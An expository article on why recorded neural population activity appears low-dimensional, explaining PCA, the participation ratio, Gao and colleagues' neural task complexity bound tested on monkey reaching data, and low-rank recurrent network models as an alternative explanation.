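# Task simplicity and the apparent low dimensionality of neural recordings

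## What it means to call neural activity low-dimensional

The dimensionality of neural activity is, roughly, the number of separate patterns needed to describe how a population of neurons fires. Neuroscientists can now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once in an awake animal, and each neuron could in principle vary independently. In practice, their activity tends to rise and fall together, and a handful of shared patterns usually accounts for most of the variation in a recording of several hundred cells. Researchers disagree about why the number is so small. It may reflect how brains work, or it may reflect the tasks that animals perform in laboratories, which are mostly short, repetitive and simple. The same doubt applies to artificial neural networks, which researchers often study on small problems or narrow sets of inputs.

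### From a recording to points in state space

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode picks up the spikes of nearby cells, and software sorts them into units, each of which is ideally one neuron. The number of spikes a unit produces in a short window gives its firing rate. With a hundred units, the activity at any moment is a list of a hundred rates, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit, called the state space. As the rates change, the point traces a trajectory.

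Suppose that the firing rates of three neurons are plotted on three axes, and that the third neuron always fires at the average rate of the other two. The points then lie on a plane, and two numbers are enough to locate any of them. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015), a study of recordings from rats, uses a similar picture, with three simulated neurons whose spike counts fall mostly near a plane. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call the number of axes the ambient dimensionality and point out that it contains no information about the structure of the activity, since it is only the number of neurons in the sample.

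Most of these results come from trial-averaged data, in which each neuron's activity is reduced to its mean over many repeats of the same condition. For example, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, analysed an experiment in which two monkeys reached from a central point to one of eight targets. The data for one monkey, H, cover 109 units and 145 to 148 trials per direction. The researchers aligned the trials to the start of the movement, kept a 600-millisecond window, smoothed the spikes and averaged all trials with the same target. At one-millisecond resolution, this gives a table with 109 rows and 600 columns for each target, or 4,800 columns in all. Each column is a point in state space, and the eight targets give eight trajectories.

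Averaging across trials reduces the variation in a neuron's spikes from one repeat to the next, which occurs even when the animal does the same thing. If that variation is independent across trials, averaging 147 of them cuts its variance to less than 1% of the original. Without averaging, the variation would scatter the points in every direction and raise the dimension count. But averaging also removes fluctuations that aren't just noise, such as those caused by an animal's attention drifting during a session. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these internal fluctuations vanish from the average because the task does not control them. A dimension count made on averaged data therefore describes only the typical response to each condition.

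Averaging is also practical because it lets analysts combine neurons from different sessions. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge either the colour or the motion of a field of dots, depending on a cue. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals (the pooled spikes of a few cells). They recorded the great majority of these in separate sessions and combined them into one "population" afterwards. Neurons recorded in separate sessions can appear correlated only if both follow the task, because the recordings can't capture moment-to-moment coordination between them.

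### Principal component analysis

Researchers usually simplify such a table with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA starts from the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the rates of each pair of neurons vary together across the columns of the table, with each neuron's own variance on the diagonal. It then finds the direction in state space along which the points spread most. Each later direction is the one with the greatest spread among those at right angles to all the earlier ones, until no directions are left. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

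Each direction is also a fixed pattern across the neurons: one cell well above its mean rate, a second slightly above, a third below. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the patterns, the activity at time t (measured from its mean) is a weighted sum of them:

x(t) = c₁(t)u₁ + c₂(t)u₂ + c₃(t)u₃ + …

The patterns stay the same and only the weights c change. When the first two or three terms reproduce most of the variance, the analyst can drop the others and plot the remaining weights against one another, which makes it possible to draw a trajectory that otherwise has too many dimensions to view. Analysts still do this routinely. *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics*, a recent study of visual and parietal cortex, averages over trials within each condition, joins the conditions into one table, runs PCA, and draws the trajectories along the top three components.

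PCA works on neural data because the activity of different neurons is partly redundant. Byron Yu, a neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* that if the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, one variable can describe both. In the article's hypothetical example, twenty dimensions might be enough to describe the activity of a hundred interconnected neurons.

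### Turning eigenvalues into a count

In real data the smaller eigenvalues shrink without reaching zero, so counting dimensions requires a rule for which ones to ignore. The traditional rule is to keep adding components until they explain a fixed share of the total variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic note that this share differs from study to study, with 80% a common choice.

The participation ratio avoids the threshold. It divides the square of the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

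PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If the covariance matrix of three neurons has eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, the participation ratio is the square of their sum (10² = 100) divided by the sum of their squares (36 + 9 + 1 = 46), or about 2.2. The points spread in three directions, but the third holds only a tenth of the variance and adds little to the ratio. Three equal eigenvalues would give a ratio of 3, and having all the variance in one direction would give 1. Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so it does not depend on the units of measurement.

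A strict count of dimensions includes every eigenvalue above zero, which gives the rank of the matrix, here 3. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio as a softer version of the rank and a lower bound on it.

In the example, the first component explains 60% of the variance and the first two explain 90%, so an 80% threshold gives two dimensions and a 95% threshold gives three. Gao and colleagues worked out how thresholds relate to the participation ratio in several smoother cases. If the eigenvalues fall off exponentially, as they do in many trial-averaged datasets, a number of components equal to the participation ratio explains about 86% of the variance. For a range of typical spectra, the figure is between 80% and 90%, so the two measures differ by little more than a constant factor. Gao and colleagues prefer the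 participation ratio because it is easier to prove things about. It equals the squared sum of the neurons' variances divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries in the covariance matrix, so it can be calculated without finding the eigenvalues.

How closely the measures agree depends on the shape of the spectrum. Suppose a thousand neurons have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The largest eigenvalue is then 100.9 and the other 999 are each 0.9. The participation ratio is about 91, yet it takes 778 components to reach 80% of the variance. One researcher could report about 90 dimensions and another nearly 800, and both would have calculated correctly. This discrepancy matters most for spectra with a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones, because the participation ratio gives the tail very little weight. The example also shows that weak correlations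 can have a large effect in a large population. A correlation of 0.1 is barely visible in a plot of one neuron against another, but here it reduces the participation ratio from 1,000 to about 91.

### Intrinsic and embedding dimensionality

Both measures count linear directions, but neural activity can lie on a curved surface. A neural manifold is the surface in state space where activity mostly stays, and neuroscientists define its dimensionality in two ways. Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent variables needed to specify a point on the manifold. Embedding dimensionality is the number of linear directions the manifold spans.

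A ring is the standard example of how intrinsic dimensionality can differ from the number of linear directions a shape occupies. One angle locates any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimensionality is one however it lies in space. A flat ring occupies two linear directions, and a ring that bends out of the plane occupies three. In a state space with many axes, it can bend into more. For example, the curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ is still a closed loop described by the single angle θ, but it spreads equally along four perpendicular directions, so its participation ratio is exactly 4.

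Jazayeri and Ostojic discuss work by Chaudhuri and colleagues, who found such a ring in the activity of head-direction cells in the mouse thalamus. These cells track which way the animal is facing, and position along the ring corresponded to the direction of the head. The ring was twisted, so its embedding dimensionality was much larger than one. In recordings from the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of mice finding their way about, Low and colleagues found a surface with an intrinsic dimensionality of about three and a much larger embedding dimensionality. Two of the three intrinsic dimensions matched the animal's position. Estimates of intrinsic and embedding dimensionality from noisy data are uncertain, and most methods appear to overestimate both.

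In the literature on neural recordings, "low-dimensional" usually refers to the embedding, and "dimensionality" without a qualifier has that meaning from here on. In the reaching experiment, only the direction of the reach and the time since it began vary in the averaged data, so the activity lies on a surface of intrinsic dimensionality two at most. That surface could still curl through dozens of linear directions, so an explanation based on the simplicity of the task also needs some limit on how sharply the activity can bend.

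### The pattern across twenty experiments

Gao and colleagues gathered results from 20 experiments to see how general the pattern was. The animals were macaques, rodents and insects. The recordings came from the hippocampus, the brainstem, the olfactory system and several parts of the cortex, including visual, prefrontal, parietal and motor areas, while the animals remembered, decided, detected stimuli or moved. In every case, a large part of the variance could be captured with few dimensions relative to the number of recorded units. One dataset needed 12 dimensions for 727 units, another 6 for 842 and another 3 for 143. No dataset needed more than 12, although the recordings ranged from 20 units to 993. The highest ratio of dimensions to units was 6 to 55, or about 11%.

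These figures are less uniform than they look side by side, because they come from separate publications whose authors chose their own cutoffs. Mante and colleagues, whose experiment is in the survey, kept the first 12 principal components to remove noise before the main analysis, so that number partly reflects how much they chose to discard. A stricter threshold would raise the counts, by an amount that depends on how much variance the small components hold. Still, chance or analytic habit alone would be unlikely to produce the same gap between the numbers of neurons and dimensions in a locust's olfactory system and a monkey's frontal lobe. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review of methods for recording across brain areas, also reports that in many areas and tasks, most of the variance in the activity of hundreds of neurons can be captured with far fewer dimensions than neurons.

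The survey cannot settle where the gap comes from, because these experiments generally recorded few of the millions of neurons in the tissue and tightly controlled behaviour, and either could keep the measured dimensionality low. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, had already asked whether the number of dimensions would grow if experimenters recorded more neurons. They answer that it often would not, because a simple task combined with smoothly varying activity limits how many dimensions the averaged response can occupy. They quantify this limit as neural task complexity. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, argue from recordings of more than 8,000 mouse neurons that strong connections among the cells confine the activity to a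 small part of state space. It is also possible that the activity is high-dimensional and that small recordings conceal this. The statistician John Cunningham raised this concern in the Simons Foundation article when he asked whether twenty dimensions would still be enough for 10,000 neurons.

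## The case that simple tasks set the limit

The theory of neural task complexity starts from two features of trial-averaged recordings. An animal passes through only a limited range of situations during a task, and its neural activity changes gradually from one situation to the next. Gao and Ganguli outlined the idea in a few paragraphs in 2015. In 2017, Gao and colleagues published the proofs and tested the theory on the monkey reaching data.

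### How often a trajectory can turn

When a monkey reaches to a single target, the population's activity traces one curve through state space over the average duration of the reach, T. If the curve were a straight line, it would occupy only one dimension. It has to bend to occupy more, and it can't bend arbitrarily fast because patterns of activity a few milliseconds apart are nearly the same. If τ is the time the pattern takes to change appreciably, the curve has room for roughly T/τ turns, so the number of dimensions can't be much larger than T/τ.

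To define τ exactly, Gao and colleagues compare the population's activity at every pair of moments in the reach. They average the similarity over all pairs separated by the same interval, then plot the result against the interval. In their recordings, the plot is close to a bell curve of the form exp(−s²/τ²), where s is the interval. The correlation length τ is therefore the interval at which similarity has fallen to about 37% of its peak. The limit on the participation ratio is then

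NTC = √(2/π) × T/τ ≈ 0.8 × T/τ

If similarity decayed exponentially instead, the factor would be 1. This makes little difference when the gap to explain is between a hundred neurons and fewer than ten dimensions.

In the full experiment, the monkey reaches in different directions, so the task has a second parameter. Time varies along a line and direction around a circle, so together they form a cylinder. Each point on the cylinder, such as 200 milliseconds into a reach to the upper left, has its own average pattern of activity, so the cylinder corresponds to a curved surface in state space.

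The argument about time also works for direction. Reaches in neighbouring directions produce similar activity, and Δ is the angle by which the direction has to change before the pattern differs appreciably. It is roughly the range of directions over which a typical neuron responds. At any one moment, a full circle of 2π radians allows about 0.8 × 2π/Δ dimensions. The surface would occupy the most linear directions if its turns in time and its turns in angle were independent of each other, in which case the two limits multiply:

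NTC = (2/π) × (T/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4T/(τΔ)

For a task with K parameters, the general formula is

NTC = C × (L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K) / (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_K)

Each L is the range of one parameter and each λ is the correlation length for that parameter. The constant C depends on the shape of the similarity curves, and for bell curves it is √(2/π) to the power K. The numerator is the volume of the task's parameter space, which the experimenter chooses. The denominator is the volume of a cell within which activity stays much the same, and researchers can only learn it from recordings. If D is the participation ratio and M is the number of recorded neurons, the theorem is

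D ≤ min(M, NTC)

Complexity in this sense has little to do with difficulty. A monkey may struggle to judge which way a faint pattern is drifting, but the task's NTC may be small if the task varies only in time and in the strength of the motion. Waving an arm about for a minute is easy but could have a much larger NTC. When a task consists of P separate conditions with no continuum between them, such as unrelated pictures, its NTC is P, because P average patterns of neural activity can't span more than P directions.

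### Why the NTC is an upper limit

Ordinary PCA uses a covariance matrix with a row and a column for each neuron. The proof instead uses a task matrix, computed from the same data, with a row and a column for each point in the task, meaning each combination of time and direction. Each entry measures how similar the population's activity is at two points. Apart from a constant factor, the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so they give the same participation ratio. The task matrix is much easier to interpret, because its entries are large where two points are close together in the task and usually smaller where they are far apart.

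The participation ratio is the squared sum of the diagonal entries divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries, so any change that keeps the sum of the diagonal and shrinks the sum of squares raises the ratio. Gao and colleagues make a series of such changes, each removing some structure from the data.

They start by replacing every entry with the average of all the entries for the same interval. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so this cannot increase the sum of squares. They can then set the similarity between distant moments to zero, which also lowers the sum. If the activity oscillates, for example, it returns to the same pattern once per cycle, so moments one cycle apart will be very similar. Setting those entries to zero gives the matrix of a trajectory that is just as smooth but never returns to an earlier pattern, so it can occupy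 more directions.

An example with three moments from a longer recording shows the effect. Each moment has a variance of 1, and the similarity is 0.8 between the first and second, 0.4 between the second and third, and 0.3 between the first and third. The formula gives 9/4.78, or about 1.88. Replacing the two neighbouring similarities with their average, 0.6, raises the result to 1.95, and then setting the similarity between the first and third to zero raises it to 2.03.

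With two or more task parameters, such as time and direction, one more step is necessary, because similarity may depend on them jointly in a complicated way. Gao and colleagues replace this joint dependence with the product of one curve for time and one for direction, chosen so that the sum of squares can again only fall. The participation ratio of such a product is the product of the separate participation ratios, so the formula multiplies the terms for each parameter. The simplified dataset now depends only on the range of each parameter and how smoothly activity varies along it. Its participation ratio is the NTC by definition, and the participation ratio of the original data can't exceed it.

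### The reaching data

Byron Yu and colleagues made the recordings for a study published in 2007, using electrode arrays in the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex, which are involved in executing and preparing movements. Gao and colleagues counted a reach as starting when the hand got to 15% of its top speed. The 600-millisecond window runs from 250 milliseconds before that point to 350 milliseconds after it. T is therefore partly the analysts' choice, and a longer window would have produced a larger NTC.

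Besides smoothing and averaging the spikes, they took the square root of each firing rate so that the most active neurons would not dominate. They also subtracted each neuron's average response across the eight directions. This removes whatever all the reaches have in common, so the dimension count describes only the differences between directions.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded units (M) | 109 | 42 |
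| Length of window (T) | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Correlation length in time (τ) | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation length in direction (Δ) | 1.82 rad (104°) | 1.91 rad (109°) |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality (D) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| D as a share of the NTC | 68% | 53% |

The correlation lengths for direction are more than twice the 45-degree gap between neighbouring targets, so the eight targets allow fewer than three dimensions at any one moment. Accounting for the passage of time multiplies this limit by a little under four in monkey H and a little over three in monkey G.

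The NTC values in the table are slightly too low because the formula assumes that T is much longer than τ, and here it is only four to five times as long. Gao and colleagues note that the formula underestimates the dimensionality of short tasks. For a bell curve with monkey H's values, the exact limit for time alone is about 4.1 instead of 3.8. Correcting for this would raise the NTC to about 11.4 for monkey H and 9.5 for monkey G, which does not change the overall conclusion.

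### Three ways to get a low count

Gao and colleagues use the theorem to distinguish three explanations for a low dimension count. If D is close to the number of neurons and far below the NTC, the experimenters have probably recorded too few neurons. If D is close to the NTC and far below the number of neurons, the task's simplicity and the activity's smoothness are enough to explain the low count, and only a more complex task could raise D. If D is far below both, some other property of the circuit must be confining the activity.

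A shortage of neurons can't explain the monkey data, since recordings from 109 units had only about seven dimensions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the task and the smoothness of the activity explain the result, and they argue that motor cortex is about as high-dimensional as it could be under these conditions. They compare the NTC to entropy in information theory, which measures how varied a neuron's spike trains are and limits how much information they can carry about a stimulus. A motion-sensitive neuron in the fly has an information rate of 90 bits per second and an entropy rate of 180, so it achieves half of the maximum. The information rate would be hard to interpret without the entropy rate. Likewise, seven dimensions seems low compared with 109 neurons but fairly high compared with the NTC limit of 10.5.

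This reading depends on what counts as close to the NTC. Monkey G's activity has 53% of the dimensions that its NTC allows, and Gao and colleagues don't specify how low that ratio would have to be to suggest that the circuit, rather than the task, limits dimensionality. The comparison explains why the count is nearer to ten than to a hundred, but it is less informative about why monkey G's count is 4.6 rather than 8.

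### Dropping neurons and shortening the task

If the task limits dimensionality, discarding some of the neurons should leave the dimensionality almost unchanged, and changing the NTC should change the dimensionality in proportion. Gao and colleagues could not make the task more complex because the experiment was already over, but they could analyse smaller pieces of it.

For each direction, they cut out random stretches of the trajectory, each 100 to 600 milliseconds long, and compared the dimensionality of each stretch with its T/τ. They also took a slice across all the directions every 10 milliseconds. The correlation length Δ varies during the reach, so these slices gave a range of values of 2π/Δ to compare with the dimensionality. They then repeated both analyses with 72 and with 36 of monkey H's 109 units, and with 21 of monkey G's 42. The dimensionality stayed close to the theoretical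 limit throughout and depended little on the number of neurons.

The result for shorter stretches is good evidence that the limit has the right form. Dropping neurons is a weaker test, because each piece of the task has so few dimensions. A full 600-millisecond trajectory in one direction has an NTC of less than four, so even 21 neurons are several times as many as necessary. Gao and colleagues derive an exact formula for random patterns, in which P patterns recorded from M neurons have a measured dimensionality of P/(1 + P/M). Four patterns would therefore have a measured dimensionality of about 3.9 with 109 neurons and 3.6 with 36. A difference that small would be hard to see in a scatter plot, whatever the reason for the low dimensionality.

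The formula also implies that recordings underestimate dimensionality when the number of neurons is close to the number of conditions. A hundred unrelated patterns recorded from a hundred neurons would have a measured dimensionality of only 50. Gao and colleagues' simulations suggest that the measured value levels off once there are about ten times as many neurons as dimensions.

Both tests also show only that a smaller piece of a simple task produces fewer dimensions, not that a more complex task would produce more.

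### The neurons nobody recorded

Gao and colleagues estimate that macaque motor cortex has roughly 500 million neurons. They also predict that even if someone recorded all of them during this task, the averaged activity would have no more than 10.5 dimensions in monkey H and 8.6 in monkey G.

This holds only if the unrecorded neurons are statistically similar to the recorded ones. The task fixes T and the range of directions, but the correlation lengths τ and Δ depend on which units the electrodes picked up. If other neurons changed their activity faster, or responded to a narrower range of directions, including them would shorten the correlation lengths and raise the limit. Halving both lengths would quadruple monkey H's NTC to 42.

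Gao and colleagues describe several cases in which the assumption could fail. In some brain areas, neurons with similar responses sit close together, so a larger electrode array would reach cells that respond differently. A recording may also cover several areas, or an area may contain several types of cell. They therefore restrict the theory to a single region whose neurons are well mixed. They argue that the prefrontal, parietal, premotor and motor cortex and the hippocampus are suitable, because almost every neuron there responds to a mixture of task parameters and there is no obvious spatial arrangement. No one can confirm this for the rest of motor cortex from the 109 units, but recordings of up to a million neurons in mice now allow more direct checks on such extrapolations.

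### Is the limit a tautology?

Gao and colleagues simulated a network in which the NTC and the measured dimensionality are far apart, so the two don't have to agree. One could reasonably suspect that they do, because both come from the same recording, and any smooth trajectory of limited length might have about as many dimensions as its length and smoothness allow.

The network has 400 model neurons. At each time step, its activity is a linear function of the activity one step earlier, plus random input. The connections form a hidden chain of activity patterns, each involving many neurons. At every step, a pattern keeps 0.3 of its own strength and receives 0.7 of the strength of the pattern before it. Signals therefore pass quickly down the chain, and the activity of individual neurons changes quickly, with a correlation length of only 7.8 time steps. The similarity curve is close to an exponential,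 so the factor in the formula is 1. An 800-step simulation has an NTC of 800/7.8, or about 102.

The measured dimensionality is only 40 because the participation ratio gives little weight to patterns with low variance. Fluctuations in each pattern carry over to all the patterns after it, so those near the end of the chain have much more variance than those near the start. One-way connectivity like this is "non-normal", meaning that the eigenvectors of the connection matrix are not at right angles to one another. It can amplify a few patterns strongly even though the network as a whole is stable.

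Suppose an animal walks at a steady pace for an hour and its neurons go through the same cycle with every stride. T/τ would be very large, but the neural trajectory would retrace a single loop and gain no dimensions after the first cycle.

At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues show that a random surface whose only structure is its smoothness reaches the limit. They simulated one with 1,000 neurons and an NTC of 26, and its measured dimensionality was also 26. The theorem allows any dimensionality from one up to the NTC, so it did not guarantee that the monkeys' values would be 53% and 68% of the NTC.

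These examples rebut the charge of tautology, but they also show how unclear the boundary between the categories is. The simulated network, at 39% of its NTC, is supposed to illustrate a circuit constraint, and monkey G, at 53%, a task constraint. The examples also do not address the objection that smoothness is itself a property of the circuit, or the claim in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) that random networks give similar counts.

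### How many neurons show the right shape

A recording could have the right number of dimensions and still distort the trajectory. This matters because neuroscientists infer how a circuit works from the shapes they see in plots of the leading components. They also can't expect to record every neuron soon. The number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1960s, and Gao and colleagues calculated that at this rate, recording whole mammalian circuits would take another 100 to 200 years.

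Suppose a circuit has three neurons and an experimenter records two of them. The recorded trajectory is a projection of the full trajectory onto the plane of those two neurons, like a shadow. If all three neurons take part in the activity at every moment, the shadow has much the same shape whichever pair the experimenter records. But if one neuron produces most of the activity and the experimenter misses it, the shadow will be badly distorted.

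Mathematicians have studied a closely related problem, in which a high-dimensional object casts a shadow on a randomly oriented space with fewer dimensions. Such random projections preserve distances surprisingly well. Gao and colleagues argue that if activity does not favour particular neurons, recording a random sample is equivalent to making a random projection, so the same theorems apply. With constants that they estimated from simulations, the number of neurons required is about

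M = (log NTC + 3.5K) / ε²

with the logarithm to base 10. Here K is again the number of task parameters, and ε is the largest fractional error in the distance between any two points on the surface. The formula aims to keep the error below ε in 95% of random samples. The published theorems also include a term that grows with the logarithm of the total number of neurons in the circuit. Gao and colleagues dropped it because the error in their simulations stopped increasing once the circuit had around 10,000 neurons.

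With two task parameters, an NTC of 10 and an error of 20%, the formula gives 200 neurons. Raising the NTC to 100 adds only 25 more. Gao and Ganguli concluded from this logarithmic growth that experimenters should make their tasks more complex, and that this wouldn't require recording from many more neurons within a region. Precision matters much more, since halving the error requires four times as many neurons. By the same formula, monkey H's 109 units would keep the worst error to about 27%, and monkey G's 42 units would keep it to about 43%. A plot based on so few neurons could have roughly the right shape but still put some points far from their true positions.

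To test the logarithmic relationship, Gao and colleagues treated the 109 and 42 recorded units as if they were the whole circuit. They drew random subsets of different sizes and measured how much each one distorted trajectories of different durations, with 200 draws for every combination of size and duration. The number of neurons needed to keep distortion at a given level rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the duration, and linear fits explained between 83% and 98% of the variation. Random samples of neurons performed nearly as well as random projections, which suggests that activity was spread fairly evenly across many neurons. In simulations where fewer neurons were active at a time, more neurons were needed, but the relationship remained logarithmic.

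These results all come from samples drawn from 109 neurons, and some samples contained more than half of the supposed circuit. The argument also depends on the assumption that the unrecorded neurons of motor cortex share the activity as evenly as these 109 do.

### A prediction for reaching in three dimensions

Gao and colleagues show how to use the theory to plan an experiment. They imagine a monkey that reaches to points all over a sphere centred on its shoulder. The task has three parameters, which are time and two angles similar to longitude and latitude. They assume that the correlation lengths will be the averages for monkeys H and G, or 136 milliseconds for time and 1.865 radians for each angle. This gives

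NTC = (2/π)^(3/2) × (600/136) × (2π/1.865) × (2π/1.865) ≈ 25.4

They conclude that the averaged activity would have at most 25 dimensions, however many neurons the experimenters recorded. About 300 neurons would be enough to recover its shape to within 20%.

This calculation lets both angles run through a full circle, which covers the sphere twice, because latitude only runs from one pole to the other, a range of π. Correcting this lowers the NTC to 12.7. That is still slightly too high, because circles of latitude shrink towards the poles and leave less room for different reaches. The number of neurons only falls from about 300 to 290, because it depends on the NTC only through its logarithm.

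The correction matters more for the value of the experiment. The average NTC for flat reaching is about 9.5, so moving to a sphere would raise the limit by about a third rather than almost triple it. With correlation lengths of more than 100 degrees, a sphere doesn't have room for many distinct patterns. To test the theory with a much higher limit, experimenters would need longer or more varied movements, or a brain area whose activity changes over shorter distances in the task.

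More complex tasks also make averaging harder, because an animal seldom returns to exactly the same situation. Gao and Ganguli therefore began to extend the theory to single trials. When noisy responses to P stimuli lie near a d-dimensional linear space, they find that M neurons are enough if, roughly, M and P both exceed d and the signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by √(MP) also exceeds d. Within limits, extra neurons can thus make up for a shorter recording.

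### How other researchers have used the argument

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, heard Ganguli present the theory in 2015. He told the Simons Foundation that the idea was "obvious in retrospect" but that nobody had said it. After the talk, he began to think about how to test whether cortical activity is truly low-dimensional. His group later recorded 10,000 neurons in mice looking at thousands of natural images.

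Other researchers used the theory to criticise the design of experiments. In *How the Brain Might Work*, Pitkow and Angelaki (2017) warn that the low-dimensional signals found in the brain may be an artefact of tasks in which an animal chooses between two options. They add that many standard tasks need only a linear transformation of the sensory input. If natural tasks were like that, they argue, an animal could connect its sensors directly to its muscles and would not need a brain. They propose studying large populations of neurons during moderately complex, naturalistic behaviour. Their case relies on more than the NTC, since a task with a large parameter space could still be linearly solvable. They also write that average activity seems to reach the limit, which overstates the figures of 53% and 68%.

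Experimenters have applied the same reasoning to their own results. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* reports on activity while monkeys wait to make a simple reach. The activity mainly encoded three quantities, the horizontal and vertical position of the endpoint and the maximum speed, which are also enough to specify the reach. The study suggests that the task may explain the small number of dimensions and predicts more when an animal has to avoid obstacles, move through a maze or make a sequence of reaches. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* cites the NTC to argue that the neural manifold researchers find depends on the structure of the task as well as on the number of cells.

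*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports a related result in artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back onto one another. When networks learned a standard set of cognitive tasks, their activity settled on surfaces with two or three intrinsic dimensions. The study links this to the tasks, in which the only important variable is the angle of the response, and the remaining dimensions come from switching the representation of that angle on and off. The result supports the general idea that simple tasks lead to simple activity, but it doesn't test the NTC directly, because the NTC limits embedding dimensionality and the study measured intrinsic dimensionality.

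Some later work attributes more to the theory than the theorem proves. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) cites Gao and Ganguli for the view that dimensionality is low and increases with task complexity. *Characterizing the nonlinear structure of shared variability in cortical neuron populations* (2019) credits Gao and colleagues with showing that more complex tasks result in higher-dimensional activity. But the theorem shows only that a more complex task raises the upper limit on dimensionality. Dimensionality itself will rise if the task was the only thing limiting it, and whether the task was the only limit is disputed.

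The 2019 study found that activity in prefrontal cortex needed many more dimensions than activity in primary visual cortex. The prefrontal recordings came from awake animals making perceptual decisions, and the visual recordings came from anaesthetised animals. A more demanding task could explain the difference, but so could activity unrelated to the task in an awake, moving animal. The study also measured variability that neurons share. Trial averaging would remove some of this variability, and the NTC does not limit the part that averaging would remove.

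Even so, the basic argument is now widely accepted. According to a commentary in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, researchers should probably expect low dimensionality because laboratory tasks and stimuli are so constrained. The commentary also cites constraints from the recurrent connections between neurons and the way their activity unfolds over time.

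## The case that the neural circuit sets the limit

Cortical neurons receive much of their input from one another, so they cannot fire independently. If the connections favour a few shared patterns, activity will stay close to those patterns in any task, and making the task more complex will add few dimensions. Neuroscientists who hold this view usually describe it in terms of neural manifolds.

Perich, Narain and Gallego, in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, define a manifold as the set of collective states that a population can reach given the constraints on its circuit. They regard it as a "meaningful biological entity" and propose that such manifolds give rise to the low-dimensional structure found across brain regions, behaviours and species. A recording contains only the states the population reached during one experiment, which may not be all the states in the manifold. The constraints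 include behaviour as well as connectivity, so the definition does not specify how much of the limit comes from the circuit.

Steven Chase, a biomedical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Nautilus' *Brains cling to old habits when learning new tricks* that his group calls the space of observed patterns the "intrinsic manifold" because they think it is "something really intrinsic to the brain".

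### How connections can confine activity

The connections in a network form a matrix with a row and a column for each neuron, and each entry is the strength of the connection from one neuron to another. The rank of the matrix is the number of linearly independent rows. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row.

Francesca Mastrogiuseppe and Srdjan Ostojic, in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied model networks whose connections are the sum of a low-rank part and a random part. In the simplest case, the low-rank part of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

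P_ij = m_i n_j / N

where N is the number of neurons, and m and n are fixed lists with one number per neuron. If r_j is the firing rate of neuron j, the total input that neuron i receives through these connections is

m_i × κ, where κ = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n_N r_N) / N

Through these connections, the network's state affects what happens next only via a single number, κ. Suppose three neurons have m = (1, 2, −1) and n = (1, 0, 1). If their rates are 2, 5 and 1, then κ is 1 and they receive inputs of 1, 2 and −1. If their rates change to 4, 0 and 2, then κ is 2 and the inputs are 2, 4 and −2. The second neuron's rate fell to zero while the other two doubled, but the inputs kept the same pattern at twice the strength.

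Activity in these models decays unless some input sustains it, so patterns that match neither m nor an external input die away. If an external input arrives as a fixed pattern I, the network's average activity lies in the plane that contains m and I. With connections of rank r, it lies in a space of r + 1 dimensions, however many neurons there are. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic simulated a network of 3,500 units and found the two leading principal components in the predicted plane. Individual units still behaved very differently, with some increasing their activity, others decreasing it and others doing both in turn.

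The random part of the connections instead adds activity in all the other directions. If this part is strong enough, the network becomes chaotic and can fluctuate in as many dimensions as it has neurons. External input tends to suppress this chaos.

### Rank and the demands of the task

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic then looked for the simplest connections that could perform four tasks. Rank one was enough for a network to respond to one stimulus and ignore another, and to detect whether the average of a noisy signal exceeded a threshold. Rank two was enough for a task in which a cue reversed which stimulus required a response, and for a version of Mante and colleagues' colour-or-motion task.

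*Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) extends the mathematics to networks with several populations of neurons. A network of rank R that receives no external input has R collective variables like κ. With enough populations, these variables can approximate any R-dimensional dynamics. Low rank therefore limits the number of internal variables, but not how complex their interactions can be.

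These models show that connectivity could keep activity low-dimensional, but the number of dimensions also depends on the input. In the network that responds to one stimulus and ignores another, the first stimulus produces two-dimensional activity and the second produces one-dimensional activity, although the connections are the same. Each unrelated input pattern also adds a dimension. Two stimuli, two cues and two recurrent patterns could therefore span six dimensions in the network with a contextual cue. A rank-two network that received a thousand unrelated images could likewise respond in about a thousand dimensions. Low-rank connections would keep the total number of dimensions low only if the inputs were few, or weak compared with the recurrent activity.

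It is also unclear whether low-rank connectivity explains low-dimensional activity or is itself a result of simple tasks. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic looked for the minimum connectivity each task needed, so the low rank of their networks partly reflects the simplicity of the tasks. An animal's cortex has to support many behaviours, and we can't infer what rank that requires from four small models.

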